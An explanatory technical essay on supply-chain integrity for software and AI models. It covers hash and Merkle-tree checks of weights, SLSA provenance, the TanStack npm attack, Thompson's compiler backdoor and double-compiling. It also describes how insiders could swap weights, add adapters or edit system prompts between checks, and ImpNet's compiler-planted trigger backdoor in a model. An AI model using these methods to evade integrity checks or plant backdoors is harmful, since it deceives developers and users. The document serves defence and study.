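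Two days later, OPSShield still did not know how the attacker had obtained the key to its update storage. The attack took about ten hours from the first probe to the fake update. Because the attacker published new version numbers, customers had no earlier hash to compare against. A pinned hash would have kept them on the old version until somebody approved a new one, but people are reluctant to delay updates to security software.

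### Why spot checks miss short attacks

If AOMEI had downloaded its own update files once a day, at a random time, and compared them with the originals, it would have had about a 1.5% chance of catching at least one of the three confirmed attacks. Hourly checks at random times would have raised this to about 31%. Checks on the hour would have missed all three, because they fell between 5:40 and 5:50, 8:33 and 8:39, and 10:35 and 10:40. To be certain of catching the shortest, AOMEI would have had to check at least every five minutes.

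The attackers had much better odds because they did not need to reach any particular computer. If a million copies of a program each check for an update once a day, about 7,000 will do so in any ten-minute period. Investigators who examine the server afterwards find the genuine files, much as an auditor at SolarWinds would have found the original source code after SUNSPOT restored it.

After its breach, Codecov set up alerts for any change to its script in cloud storage. Because the change itself triggers the alert, even a brief change should be caught, as long as the attacker can't switch the alerts off and somebody can tell a planned release from an unplanned one. The other solution is for users to check every copy as they receive it, which is how OVHcloud's customer caught the replaced files.

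### Checking weights as a server loads them

When an AI model's server starts, it reads the weights from storage into the memory of its GPUs (the chips that run the model), and it may then run for days. An insider who can write to that storage could use SUNSPOT's method, replacing a file just before a server starts and restoring it afterwards. The server would use the altered weights until its next restart.

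Access controls make it harder to replace a model's weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting the weights of deployed models, keeping them on secure servers and restricting who can reach them. However, an insider who legitimately holds the encryption key could encrypt a different model and store that instead. To detect the replacement, the server has to check the weights it loads.

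A single hash of the whole file is awkward for this purpose because the server has to read all of it, perhaps hundreds of gigabytes, before it can verify any part.

A *Merkle tree* lets the server check each piece separately. Suppose that the weights file has four blocks, B1 to B4. H is the hash function, and the symbol ‖ means that two hashes are joined end to end. The developer computes:

- h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), h3 = H(B3) and h4 = H(B4)
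- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

When the server reads B3, it hashes the block to get h3. It takes h4 from the stored tree and computes H(h3 ‖ h4), which should be h34. It then takes h12 from the stored tree, computes H(h12 ‖ h34) and compares the result with the trusted root. If anyone has altered B3, its hash will be different, and so will every hash calculated from it, so the server can reject the block without reading B1, B2 or B4.

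The attacker can't fix the mismatch by editing h4 or h12, because that would require finding different inputs that give the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a function such as SHA-256. The tree can therefore be stored on the same untrusted disk as the weights, and only the 32-byte root needs protection.

The root has to be stored where people with write access to the weights cannot change it. A developer who keeps it in an ordinary settings file next to the weights has repeated AOMEI's mistake. The evaluators could include the root in their signed statement about the checkpoint they tested. Alternatively, the developer could make it part of the server's start-up configuration and have the hardware report that configuration to outsiders.

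### Tinfoil's design

Tinfoil (2026) has published a working system of the second kind. The company sells access to AI models that it runs in hardware-protected environments, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. Tinfoil packages a model's files into a read-only disk image, builds a Merkle tree over its 4-kilobyte blocks and puts the root hash in the start-up settings of the server's operating system. When the machine starts, the processor measures those settings and signs a report of the measurement, which customers' software can check when it sends a request.

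As the model loads, a Linux component called dm-verity checks every block read from the disk. If a block doesn't match, the model-serving program gets an error instead of the data. The server checks and loads each block in one step, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the load. Android phones have used the same method to protect their system files since 2013.

Tinfoil reports that the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the stored model, which is consistent with a 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the check, so a five-minute load would take nine minutes. This delay occurs mainly when the server starts, and the model then runs at full speed because the weights are already in GPU memory. A few extra minutes seem minor for a server that runs for a week, but they would matter more to a company that constantly starts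 and stops servers as demand changes.

Anyone can download an open model, repeat Tinfoil's packaging and confirm that the root hash matches. With a closed model, customers can see only that the hash has not changed since their last request. To link that hash to their tests, evaluators would have to package the files the same way, because the root hash covers the whole disk image, so a different layout would change it.

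### Hashing on the GPU

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved the hash calculation to the GPU. They cite the sabotage at ByteDance as a reason to check models regularly, ideally before every use, but CPUs are slow at this. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU.

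Sentry hashes the weights after they arrive in GPU memory. Thousands of small processing units each hash a block of 8,192 bytes, then combine the results in pairs until only the root remains. The best version was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using the SHA3 hash function. The gains for SHA-256 were smaller because many CPUs have special instructions for it.

A simple version that first copied the weights into one continuous block needed enough extra memory for a second copy of the model, or 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL. The version that hashed the weights in place needed only 54 megabytes extra. The tests all used small models on a single GPU, so the results don't show how the system would perform on a large model spread across dozens of chips.

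Sentry can also check training data, which partly addresses the problem of files that change while a job is reading them. Training programs usually shuffle their data, so a hash that depends on the order would not match. Gan and Ghodsi use a *lattice hash*, which in effect hashes each example separately and adds the results:

LtHash = h(M1) + h(M2) + … + h(Mk) mod q

Here M1 to Mk are the training examples, and "mod q" means the sum wraps around at a fixed size. In one test with an image dataset, checking the data took 13% of the time needed to prepare it, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor. But the total is complete only after the job has read all the data, so by the time a mismatch appears, the model has already learned from the altered examples. The developer would then have to discard the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Because the total is the same in any order, the check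 also cannot detect someone feeding the model genuine examples in a harmful sequence.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose a similar system for models of more than 100 gigabytes. They state that it cuts the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they give no detailed timings. The claim is plausible, since moving such a model to a GPU would take about three seconds at the transfer rate they quote, 32 gigabytes a second.

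Their sample code has a more serious but easily fixed problem. It reads the model file to compute its hash, then opens the file again to load the model. Someone could replace the file between the two reads, which is the gap the system is meant to close. The system does not yet protect against someone who tampers with the checking program itself, because that protection depends on future hardware that extends a protected environment to the GPU.

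### What a matching root hash leaves open

All these checks assume the expected hash is right. An engineer who can change both the weights and the approved root can deploy any model and pass every check. Changes to the root therefore need a second person's approval and a permanent log, as signing requests do. Customers or auditors who hold their own copies of past roots would at least notice an unannounced change, as OVHcloud's customer did.

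The serving code needs protection too. Somebody who controls it could skip the check, load a second model alongside the approved one or send a few chosen customers' questions elsewhere. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people running Sentry's signing and verification are honest, which leaves many insiders out of the threats they consider. Tinfoil's hardware report covers the software as well as the root hash, so replacing the code should change the report. Somebody still has to examine the approved code and confirm that it only serves the approved model, and customers have to trust the hardware's maker.

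Even when the code and original weights are genuine, an *adapter* can change how the model behaves. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers use to specialise a model without retraining all of it. In a common type called LoRA, the server leaves an original table of weights, W, unchanged and calculates with W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a typical adapter might contain only 0.4% as many numbers. The adapter is usually a separate file, so adding a harmful one does not change the hash of W.

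The system prompt is also separate from the weights, as the change to Grok's instructions showed. Spoczynski and Melara say that current systems cannot attest to a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while also verifying each part efficiently. A simpler partial solution is to add the adapters and system prompt to the evaluators' signed statement. That statement would be easy to keep current for weights that change every few months, but a company that edits its system prompt several times a week would need a new approval each time. Reviewers who approve changes that often may stop reading them carefully.

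A load-time check also doesn't cover later changes. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and an intruder with enough access could edit them. The server could hash its memory again every hour, and Sentry might be fast enough to make this practical, but an attacker could make a change and reverse it between two checks. Recomputing some of the model's answers on a separate machine could catch such a change, but only if the sample included an answer that the altered weights affected.

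## SLSA: what build provenance proves and what it assumes about insiders

A matching hash shows that a server has loaded the approved file, but not how that file was made. A provenance record documents how it was made, and SLSA sets out what the record should contain, who should sign it and how to check it. Version 1.2 grades projects on two separate scales, called tracks. The Build track covers the step from source code to finished artifact, and the Source track covers how changes to the source code are approved.

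### Build levels

The Build levels measure how hard it would be to forge an artifact's provenance. They do not measure whether the code is any good.

Build Level 1 requires provenance but does not require it to be signed. This provenance is easy to fake, so it is mainly useful for catching mistakes, such as building a release from the wrong version of the code.

Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted service, not on someone's own computer, and the service must sign the provenance. If anyone later alters the artifact or its provenance, the two will no longer match. This guarantees little protection against insiders. According to SLSA, forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one, and the level mostly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could get fired.

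Level 3 protects the build service from its own users. The service runs each user's commands in a *build environment*, often a temporary virtual machine. A separate *control plane* starts the builds, observes them and writes the provenance. At Level 3, build environments must have no access to the key used to sign the provenance. No build may influence another, even if they run at the same time, run one after the other or share a *cache* (stored results that later builds reuse).

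The key has to be kept separate from the build because a build runs whatever commands its author chose, and one of those commands could use the key to sign a false record. Without access to the key, the build can supply only the name and hash of the finished file, and the control plane fills in or checks everything else.

An attacker's build can still report a false hash, but SLSA does not treat this as a problem. The build might report the hash of the genuine program, for example, but it could get the same result by copying the genuine file. The provenance record would still list the attacker's source code, so anyone checking the record would reject it.

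Level 3 should stop an attack that closely resembles SUNSPOT, which replaced source code at SolarWinds while the product was compiling. In the specification's example, a malicious build waits on a shared machine for another build to start, then swaps that build's source files. The provenance for the altered build still lists the original files. Running each build on its own fresh virtual machine prevents this, unless the attacker controls the platform that creates the machines.

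### Source levels

Source Level 1 requires only a version control system such as Git. At Level 2, nobody can rewrite the history of the official code, and the system that hosts it issues signed records of who changed what and when. Level 3 adds rules that the host enforces automatically, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to each change.

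Level 4 also closes some loopholes in ordinary code review. Approval applies to the final version of a change, so an author can't get a harmless version approved and then edit it. Approval in one repository doesn't carry over to another.

However, SLSA permits an organisation to let a "trusted robot" merge changes without a second person. It defines a trusted robot as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. An AI coding agent would struggle to meet that definition, since anyone who writes its instructions influences what it does. SLSA also warns that anyone who controls a robot account can use it to approve their own work.

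### Checking a record

Provenance gives no protection until a verifier checks it. The verifier might be a package registry, a deployment system or the program that installs software on a user's computer. Its operator first gives it a list of trusted build platforms, with each platform's public key and the highest Build level the operator trusts that platform to meet.

Each record has a *subject*, which is the artifact's name and hash. The other main fields are:

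- *buildType*, the kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters
- *externalParameters*, the choices of whoever started the build, such as the repository, branch and build script
- *internalParameters*, optional settings that the platform chose for itself
- *resolvedDependencies*, the files that the build fetched, ideally with their hashes
- *builder*, the platform that ran the build
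- *metadata*, such as the build's identification number and its start and finish times

The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the hash in the record matches the file. It then compares the record's fields with its *expectations*, the values that an authentic release should have. SLSA illustrates this with an imaginary program called MyPackage, whose official code is in the repository good/my-package. Its producer builds releases from the main branch on a platform called Awesome Builder. An attacker copies the repository to evilfork/my-package, adds malicious code and asks the same platform to build it.

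| Check | Expected | Official build | Attacker's build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Awesome Builder's key | Valid | Valid |
| Hash | Same as the file's | Match | Match |
| Builder | Awesome Builder | Match | Match |
| Repository | good/my-package | good/my-package | evilfork/my-package |
| Branch | main | main | main |
| Build script | release.yml | release.yml | release.yml |
| Decision | | Accept | Reject |

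The attack can be detected because the platform's signed record accurately names a repository other than the official one, even though the signature and hash are valid. Editing that entry would invalidate the signature. The attacker could pass the check by building from the official repository, but that would produce the genuine program.

The verifier should also reject any parameter it doesn't recognise. Otherwise an attacker could build the official code with an extra compiler setting that changes what the code does.

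Expectations can come from the producer, the source repository or the previous release. In the last case, the verifier raises an alert when something changes, which is easy to set up but means accepting the first release on trust.

### Which insiders the framework stops

SLSA's instructions for checking expectations assume an attacker who can start builds and publish packages, but who can't change the official source code and has no inside access to trusted systems. Many insiders have more access than that, and the threat list in version 1.2 covers some of these insiders. The list runs from a malicious producer (A), through changes to the source (B and C), the build (D and E) and the published file (F and G), to users who choose the wrong package or use it unsafely (H and I).

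The framework works best against an ordinary developer acting alone. Source Level 4 prevents the developer from adding code without approval, and the check on expectations blocks a release built from a private copy of the code. But the specification does not address a harmful change that looks innocent, or a colleague who approves everything unread. It also leaves the producer to make sure that nobody controls two accounts that can approve changes. The person behind Jia Tan may have tried to gain that kind of control at XZ.

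A project owner has more options. Some build platforms let owners log in to a running build to debug it, and an owner could use this access to alter the result. At Build Level 3, the login must appear among the external parameters, so a verifier that isn't set to allow it will reject the release. An owner of the source repository could instead switch off the review rule, add a malicious change and switch the rule back on. The Source track requires the host to record which rules were in force at each change, and a gap resets the rule's history. This leaves evidence if the host is honest, but someone has to check the record to find it.

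SLSA largely assumes that build-platform administrators can be trusted. The specification states that Build Level 3 "does not cover compromise of the build platform itself". An administrator with access to the signing key can sign any record. The specification advises users to find out how many employees have such access and whether sensitive actions need a second person's approval, but the platform's operator may answer these questions without an outside audit. A future Platform Operations track might turn some of this advice into requirements.

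Somebody who can edit the verifier's expectations can publish a malicious program without forging its build record. They could add evil/my-package to the list of acceptable repositories and build from there, and the record would be accurate. SLSA recommends requiring a second person to approve changes to expectations, which would prevent one person from doing this alone. But no Build level requires this approval, so a Level 3 label doesn't show that it is in place.

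Two colluding reviewers can defeat Source Level 4, and the specification states that it does not address collusion. A producer can require more reviewers, or more senior ones, but with diminishing returns. The source records should at least help investigators find out who was involved.

If the producer itself is malicious, SLSA offers users of closed software no solution. They have to judge whether the company's reputation and legal exposure give it enough reason to act honestly. For open-source software, an active community might notice the tampering. At an AI developer, the controls may help against an executive who tampers with a model in violation of company policy, because that executive is an insider, but an executive who can rewrite the policy is in practice the producer.

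### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google had already built a system of this kind for Borg, the software that runs its services across its data centres. Google (2019) announced the system, Binary Authorization for Borg, as a way to reduce insider risk. Google later put the system's main ideas into SLSA.

*Binary Authorization for Borg* describes Google's process as of May 2024. Most source code needs approval from at least one engineer besides its author. A locked-down build system then compiles it and signs the provenance. When somebody asks Borg to run the result, Borg checks the code and its settings against a policy for that service. If the job fails the check, Borg won't start it or issue the credentials it would need to prove its identity to other services, even if the person asking has the right to deploy software.

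By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code in the official repository. Settings need the same review as code, since a changed setting can be as harmful as a changed program. The policy, which sets the verifier's expectations, is itself code, so an insider who wants to loosen it needs somebody else's approval.

At least once a day, another process compares running jobs with the current policies. If it finds a job that no longer complies, it notifies the service's owners but does not stop the job.

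Engineers can also override the check in an emergency, such as when restoring a failed service requires running unreviewed code or when the checking system itself has broken. The engineer sets an emergency flag and gives a reason. The system logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, then notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service.

A malicious engineer could use this route too, and the system would record the attack rather than prevent it. How much that matters depends on how quickly somebody reads the alert and how quickly the harm occurs. A program that copies private data might finish in a minute, but a swapped AI model would usually have to stay in service for longer to do much damage, so a prompt alert could be nearly as useful as blocking the swap.

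Services that don't handle sensitive data are another exception and can have a looser policy or none. Outside code also often doesn't get the same scrutiny as Google's own. Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", for which it uses alternative controls that it doesn't describe. So AI developers can learn a good deal from this system about deploying a finished model, but much less about supervising the experiments that produce one.

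### TanStack: malicious packages with accurate provenance

TanStack publishes free libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages on npm (84 in total), according to NIST's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026). The malware stole passwords and keys and used them to spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The same compromise reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

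TanStack built its releases on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. The service gave each release job a temporary digital identity, which the job could use to publish to npm and sign provenance. Another TanStack job, which shared a cache with the release job, ran outsiders' proposed code before anyone had approved it. The attackers used that job to put malicious files in the cache. The next release job loaded those files, and the code in them took the job's identity from the machine's memory. The malware then published its own packages directly to npm.

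Neither the release script nor the official source code had changed. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the provenance of one malicious package. That provenance lists TanStack's repository, the main branch, the normal release script and GitHub's build machines. A verifier that compared these with the expected values would have accepted the package, just as it accepted the official build of MyPackage. Stricter code review would not have helped either, because the attackers didn't need anyone to approve their code.

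Other signs were easier to see. Kurmi compared clean and malicious versions of one package and found that the malicious version had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times as large. Its main malicious file was outside the folders listed for inclusion in the package's settings. The release job had also failed its tests, so its normal publishing step never ran, yet new packages appeared on npm.

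SLSA's maintainers think an alert for packages published during failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes. It seems a sensible precaution that takes little effort. The maintainers acknowledge that the alert isn't a complete defence, since attackers who fully control the code inside a trusted build can still produce provenance that passes every check.

### Did the attack defeat Build Level 3?

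Kurmi of StepSecurity, the company that discovered the compromise, wrote that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Several other reports included much the same claim. If it was right, the attackers had defeated the protections of SLSA's highest Build level.

SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's provenance meets only Level 2. That level does not require the platform to isolate builds from one another or keep the signing identity inaccessible to the build. Level 3 requires both and explicitly rules out cache poisoning, so a platform that met it would have blocked the attackers' route.

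The maintainers seem to be right on this point, although they have an interest in the answer and any standard will look sound if its defenders can always blame the platform. The rule about caches was in the specification before the attack, and TanStack's cache plainly broke it. The record that Kurmi reproduces doesn't contain a Build level. The verifier has to supply one from its own list of trusted platforms, and SLSA's default is Level 1 if the list doesn't provide one. Anyone who credited these packages with Level 3 trusted the platform too much.

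The mistake is still worrying, because if specialists in supply-chain security can take a valid signature as proof of Level 3, ordinary npm users probably will too.

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 also means that users depend on the platform instead of on every developer who can influence the build. GitHub's current route to Level 3 requires a project to use a shared build script instead of writing its own, so users must also trust whoever controls that script. They have to trust fewer people overall, but each of those people can do more damage.

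Provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. Kurmi and SLSA's maintainers agree on this limit, which matters more than the level. The maintainers concede that in TanStack's case "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended". Level 3 would make the record more reliable, but someone would still have to decide whether the build it describes was a good one. No level checks whether a project has set up its jobs safely. TanStack's decision to run outsiders' code with the project's own privileges was outside the framework's scope, and on a Level 3 platform the same mistake could still have exposed other passwords and keys.

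TanStack admitted it had been too careless and considered restricting outside contributions, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*. In June 2026, GitHub changed its service so that less trusted jobs can't modify caches that other jobs use. By default, it also stopped a common type of job from fetching outsiders' code.

In May, npm had introduced an option called staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second login factor. This should stop an attacker who has stolen only a build's identity, but not a malicious maintainer, who could give the approval. Independent rebuilders could also have helped, because a copy built without the poisoned cache would have differed from the published one.

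### Who controls the training cluster

SLSA can cover any fixed file, so a checkpoint can have provenance and a training job can count as a build. The Build track assumes that the people who start builds are separate from those who run the platform. At an AI developer, researchers start the training jobs and infrastructure engineers run the cluster, but one person may do both, which would be hard to avoid in a small team.

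Training also involves more human intervention than compiling a program. If a job stalls in its third week, an engineer may log in to the machines, change a setting and restart the job. To meet Build Level 3, the cluster would have to prevent such changes or list them as external parameters. A record with 50 logins would be accurate, but nobody could have written down in advance what a normal record should look like.

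It would be better to make changes through the repository. The engineer would propose the new setting, a colleague would approve it, and the control plane would restart the job with the updated file. The provenance would then list approved versions rather than unexplained logins. This would slow the engineer down while thousands of expensive chips sit idle, so the developer would probably also need an emergency override like Google's.

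TanStack's problem could recur in AI training if many jobs can write to the storage where a developer keeps prepared data and checkpoints. Someone running a small experiment could replace a checkpoint just before the main training job resumes from it. The main job's provenance would list the right code and settings, but the final model would contain whatever the replacement had added.

SLSA's rule for caches, which fits this case well, is that either only the control plane can write to the cache or every entry has its own Level 3 provenance. For checkpoints, the control plane could record a hash whenever the job saves one and check the file against that hash before the job resumes. This takes very little compute compared with training.

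### Who can reach the signing key

Having the training script sign the checkpoint when the job finishes would be simplest, but it would give all the code in the job, including every outside package it loads, access to the signing key. Any of that code could then sign a false record, much as the malicious files in TanStack's cache did.

A separate service should therefore hold the key. It would start the job, record the code version and settings, receive the hash of the finished checkpoint and sign the result. Neither researchers nor the AI agents that work for them should be able to log in to this service. If it ran on the same cluster as the job, under the same administrators, the separation would protect against researchers but not against those administrators.

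An AI developer that rents its chips could ask the cloud company to run the signing service. An executive at the developer could then no longer order an employee to sign a false record. But the cloud company's administrators could still tamper with the service, and it would record only what it could observe. If the developer's own engineers controlled the software inside the rented machines, the cloud company might unknowingly sign a false record of what a job did.

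### What counts as source

SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, without later modification. Training code, settings and reward scripts fit this definition, but most training data does not. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than half a million years to read 100 trillion tokens.

Datasets are therefore dependencies, and so is any earlier checkpoint that a training job starts from. Build Level 3 requires a complete list of external parameters but only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, so a training job could meet Level 3 with a record that leaves out a poisoned dataset. Even if the record lists the dataset, the job's level doesn't cover how the dataset was made, because SLSA rates each artifact separately.

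SLSA lets a project reach Level 3 even if its dependencies have not. This is a reasonable compromise for ordinary software, since few projects would ever qualify otherwise. For AI models, though, the rule is loosest about the inputs that most affect the model's behaviour. The first draft of the specification had a fourth level that required builds to list every dependency and use no others. Version 1.2 mentions this only as a possible future addition.

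AI developers could already keep a list of approved dataset and checkpoint hashes in the repository, require two people to approve each change to it, and have training jobs check their inputs against it. Because the provenance identifies the exact version of the repository, it would also identify the version of the list. Filtering and packing the data should count as builds too, with their own provenance, so that an investigator could trace a packed file back to the documents it came from.

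With these additions, a lone researcher could not quietly add a dataset to the main training job, but the second reviewer would still be approving data that nobody had read in full. Under Source Level 4, reviewers should see a change in a form they can understand. For a large dataset, that might mean a random sample, a summary of its sources and a language model's report on it.

Few AI developers would publish records this detailed, because the records would reveal how they train their models. SLSA has a format for such cases, the *verification summary attestation*. A verifier examines the full provenance, then signs a short statement that an artifact with a particular hash passed a particular policy. Customers can check the statement without seeing the datasets or settings. They have to trust the verifier, and the specification warns that the format does not protect against a malicious insider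 at the verifier. An outside auditor could be the verifier, but would need access to the original records and the approved lists.

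## Compromised compilers and the double-compilation test

A provenance record can accurately list a program's source code, build script and build platform even if a tampered compiler has added a backdoor to the program. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. It also has source code of its own, which developers usually compile with an older version of the compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how to use this to insert a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code.

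### Thompson's backdoor

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, began with a harmless example of how a compiler can contain something its source code doesn't. Suppose a programmer wants the C compiler, itself written in C, to accept \v as a name for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler doesn't recognise \v, so the programmer must first write the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. After compiling and installing that version, they can replace the 11 with \v. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

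Thompson hid a backdoor the same way. He added two pieces of code to the compiler. The first recognized when the compiler was processing login, the program that checks passwords on Unix, and made login accept an extra password that Thompson knew. The second recognized when the compiler was processing a new version of itself, and inserted both pieces into the result. Thompson could then compile this version, install it and delete both pieces from the source. Anyone who later used it to compile the clean source would get another infected compiler, which would also produce infected login programs.

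Rebuilding from reviewed source code doesn't stop this attack, because the infected compiler does the rebuilding. A clean build server would have removed SUNSPOT at SolarWinds, but Thompson's backdoor would have returned when engineers installed the infected compiler on the new server. Reproducible builds would also have contained the backdoor if everyone used the same infected compiler.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the idea in 1974, ten years before Thompson's account, in a security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Thompson credited an Air Force document that he could no longer find. He also tried the attack himself. According to Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he infected the compiler of another group at Bell Labs, and the infected version never left the company. The attack eventually failed because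 of a bug, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The group noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time they recompiled it, and they experimented until they broke the part that copied itself, though Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found.

### XcodeGhost and other infected tools

Attackers have since infected real development tools, though usually by simpler means. In 2015, some iPhone app developers installed a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing and compiling apps. The counterfeit added malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, to the apps they built. FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were infected, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2. Many of them got into Apple's official store.

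XcodeGhost, like Thompson's attack, left the developers' own source code clean, but there is no sign in these accounts that it copied itself into later versions of Xcode. A developer could remove it by installing the genuine tool and rebuilding the app, whereas Thompson's backdoor was in the official compiler and in later compilers built with it.

The ShadowHammer attackers, who tampered with ASUS's updater, also targeted at least three games companies, where they changed one line in the developers' programming software so that Microsoft's Visual Studio used a tampered library instead of the genuine one. Wheeler also lists Octopus Scanner, malware that put backdoors in projects made with the programming tool NetBeans and spread through the build process and the files it produced. Mike Stute, a programmer, described an attack closer to Thompson's, in which a former graduate student had infected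 a university compiler so thoroughly that recompiling it from source did not help. His account is plausible, but the only evidence for it is his memory.

### Compiling the compiler twice

In a short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack. David A. Wheeler developed the idea into a full method, *diverse double-compiling*, and proved that it works under stated assumptions.

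Let s be the compiler's source code and A the compiled compiler that somebody wants to check. T is a second compiler for the same language, preferably written by different people. Let c(s, X) be the file that results from compiling s with compiler X. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler: B1 = c(s, T)
2. Compile the same source with the result: B2 = c(s, B1)
3. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

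B1 will almost certainly differ from A, because the same program can be expressed in machine instructions in many ways and T translates programs differently from A. But both files should behave as s describes. Wheeler compares this with compiling a program that prints the answer to 2 + 2. Two compilers will produce different machine code, but both versions should print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its "answer" is the file it produces when it compiles s. B1 should therefore produce the same file from s that an uncompromised copy of A would.

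This assumes that the developers made A by compiling s with a compiler built from s, which is common because it applies the compiler's latest improvements to the compiler itself. If they used a different compiler, the tester compiles that compiler's source in the first step and s in the second.

Suppose that any compiler built from s produces machine code in style a, while T produces it in style t. Whether a file is infected depends on both its source and the compiler that made it, since an infected compiler can add the backdoor.

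| | A and T clean | A infected, T clean | A and T share the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler under test, A | Clean, style a | Infected, style a | Infected, style a |
| A compiles s | Clean, style a | Infected, style a | Infected, style a |
| T compiles s, giving B1 | Clean, style t | Clean, style t | Infected, style t |
| B1 compiles s, giving B2 | Clean, style a | Clean, style a | Infected, style a |
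| B2 compared with A | Match | No match | Match |

When A compiles its own source, it reproduces itself exactly, infected or not, so that check alone can't detect the backdoor. If T is clean, an infected A fails the double-compilation test because T has no code for reinserting the backdoor. In the last column, T inserts the same backdoor into B1, so the files match and the test passes despite the backdoor.

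### What has to be true for the test to work

The compiler built from s must be deterministic, giving the same output every time it receives the same input. T doesn't have to be deterministic, as long as the compiler it produces behaves correctly.

The tester also needs the exact source code and settings that the developers used for A. T has to interpret that source as they intended, including any non-standard features of the language. Neither T nor the computer running the test may add the same backdoor. T can be slow, produce inefficient code or even be malicious in some other way, as long as this does not affect the result.

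An infected operating system could also show the tester a clean copy of A while running an infected one. Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its disk, or treating more of the operating system as part of the compiler being tested.

If these conditions hold and the files match, A corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to check that the source code is harmless. An attacker might add a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 and delete it from version 3. If the developers compile version 3 with version 2, the new compiler will be infected even though its source is clean. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends running the test on every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

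The test gives defenders an advantage because an attacker can evade it only by infecting both A and whichever compiler the tester will use as T, with matching effects. The tester can choose T after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers or write a private one.

### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC compiler as T. The files did not match, although nobody had tampered with anything. One cause was a known bug in how tcc handled certain 8-bit numbers. The other was two unused bytes that tcc never set, so they varied between builds. After Wheeler fixed both problems, the files were identical.

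The second demonstration used two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one deliberately infected. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. The double-compilation test produced a match for the clean compiler and a mismatch for the infected one. When Wheeler compared the mismatched files, the extra code was easy to recognise, because a compiler doesn't need code that looks specifically for a login program.

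The third test was on GCC, with Intel's compiler as T. Wheeler got an exact match, but only after a long search for the causes of earlier failures. GCC's output included the name of the folder it was built in, so Wheeler had to use the same folder name each time. GCC's build process also failed to recompile one supporting library, although the documentation said it would.

Wheeler wanted to check the copy of GCC distributed with Fedora Linux, but Fedora had not kept enough information to recreate it. Wheeler built and tested a new copy instead. The result shows that the method works on a large compiler, but not that the compilers in use at the time were clean.

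Later, developers applied the method to the compiler in GNU Mes, a project for building a whole operating system from a very small starting program. They compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the systems shared so much software.

### A tampered compiler for AI models

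AI developers use a second kind of compiler to make models run faster. It turns a model built in a general framework such as PyTorch into code for a particular chip, often merging several calculations into one. Compilation can therefore change a model after its weights are final.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of how an attacker could exploit this step. They modified TVM, a popular open-source model compiler, so that it added a hidden check to the models it compiled. If the input contained a secret pattern, the model gave an answer chosen by the attacker. In one example, a text filter correctly flagged a violent message but passed a version containing the pattern. In their tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

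Inspecting the training data or the original model would not reveal the backdoor, which is in neither. The weights don't change, so their hash would still match the evaluated checkpoint's. Clifford and colleagues took apart an infected copy of BERT, a small language model, and found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. They considered this too little to find reliably without knowing the attack in advance.

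Ordinary testing is also unlikely to trigger the backdoor. The text pattern was one of about 4.8 million possibilities and did not occur in Wikipedia. A tester who knew what kind of pattern to look for could perhaps try them all on a small model. Trying every possible image pattern would be infeasible, because there were 2^300 of them.

ImpNet is more like XcodeGhost than Thompson's attack, because it does not copy itself into new versions of TVM. Recompiling the model with a clean copy of TVM would remove it. An attacker could distribute a precompiled model, distribute an infected copy of the compiler, or contribute the malicious code to the compiler's public source, much as Jia Tan did with XZ. Reviewers would have a chance of finding it only in the last case.

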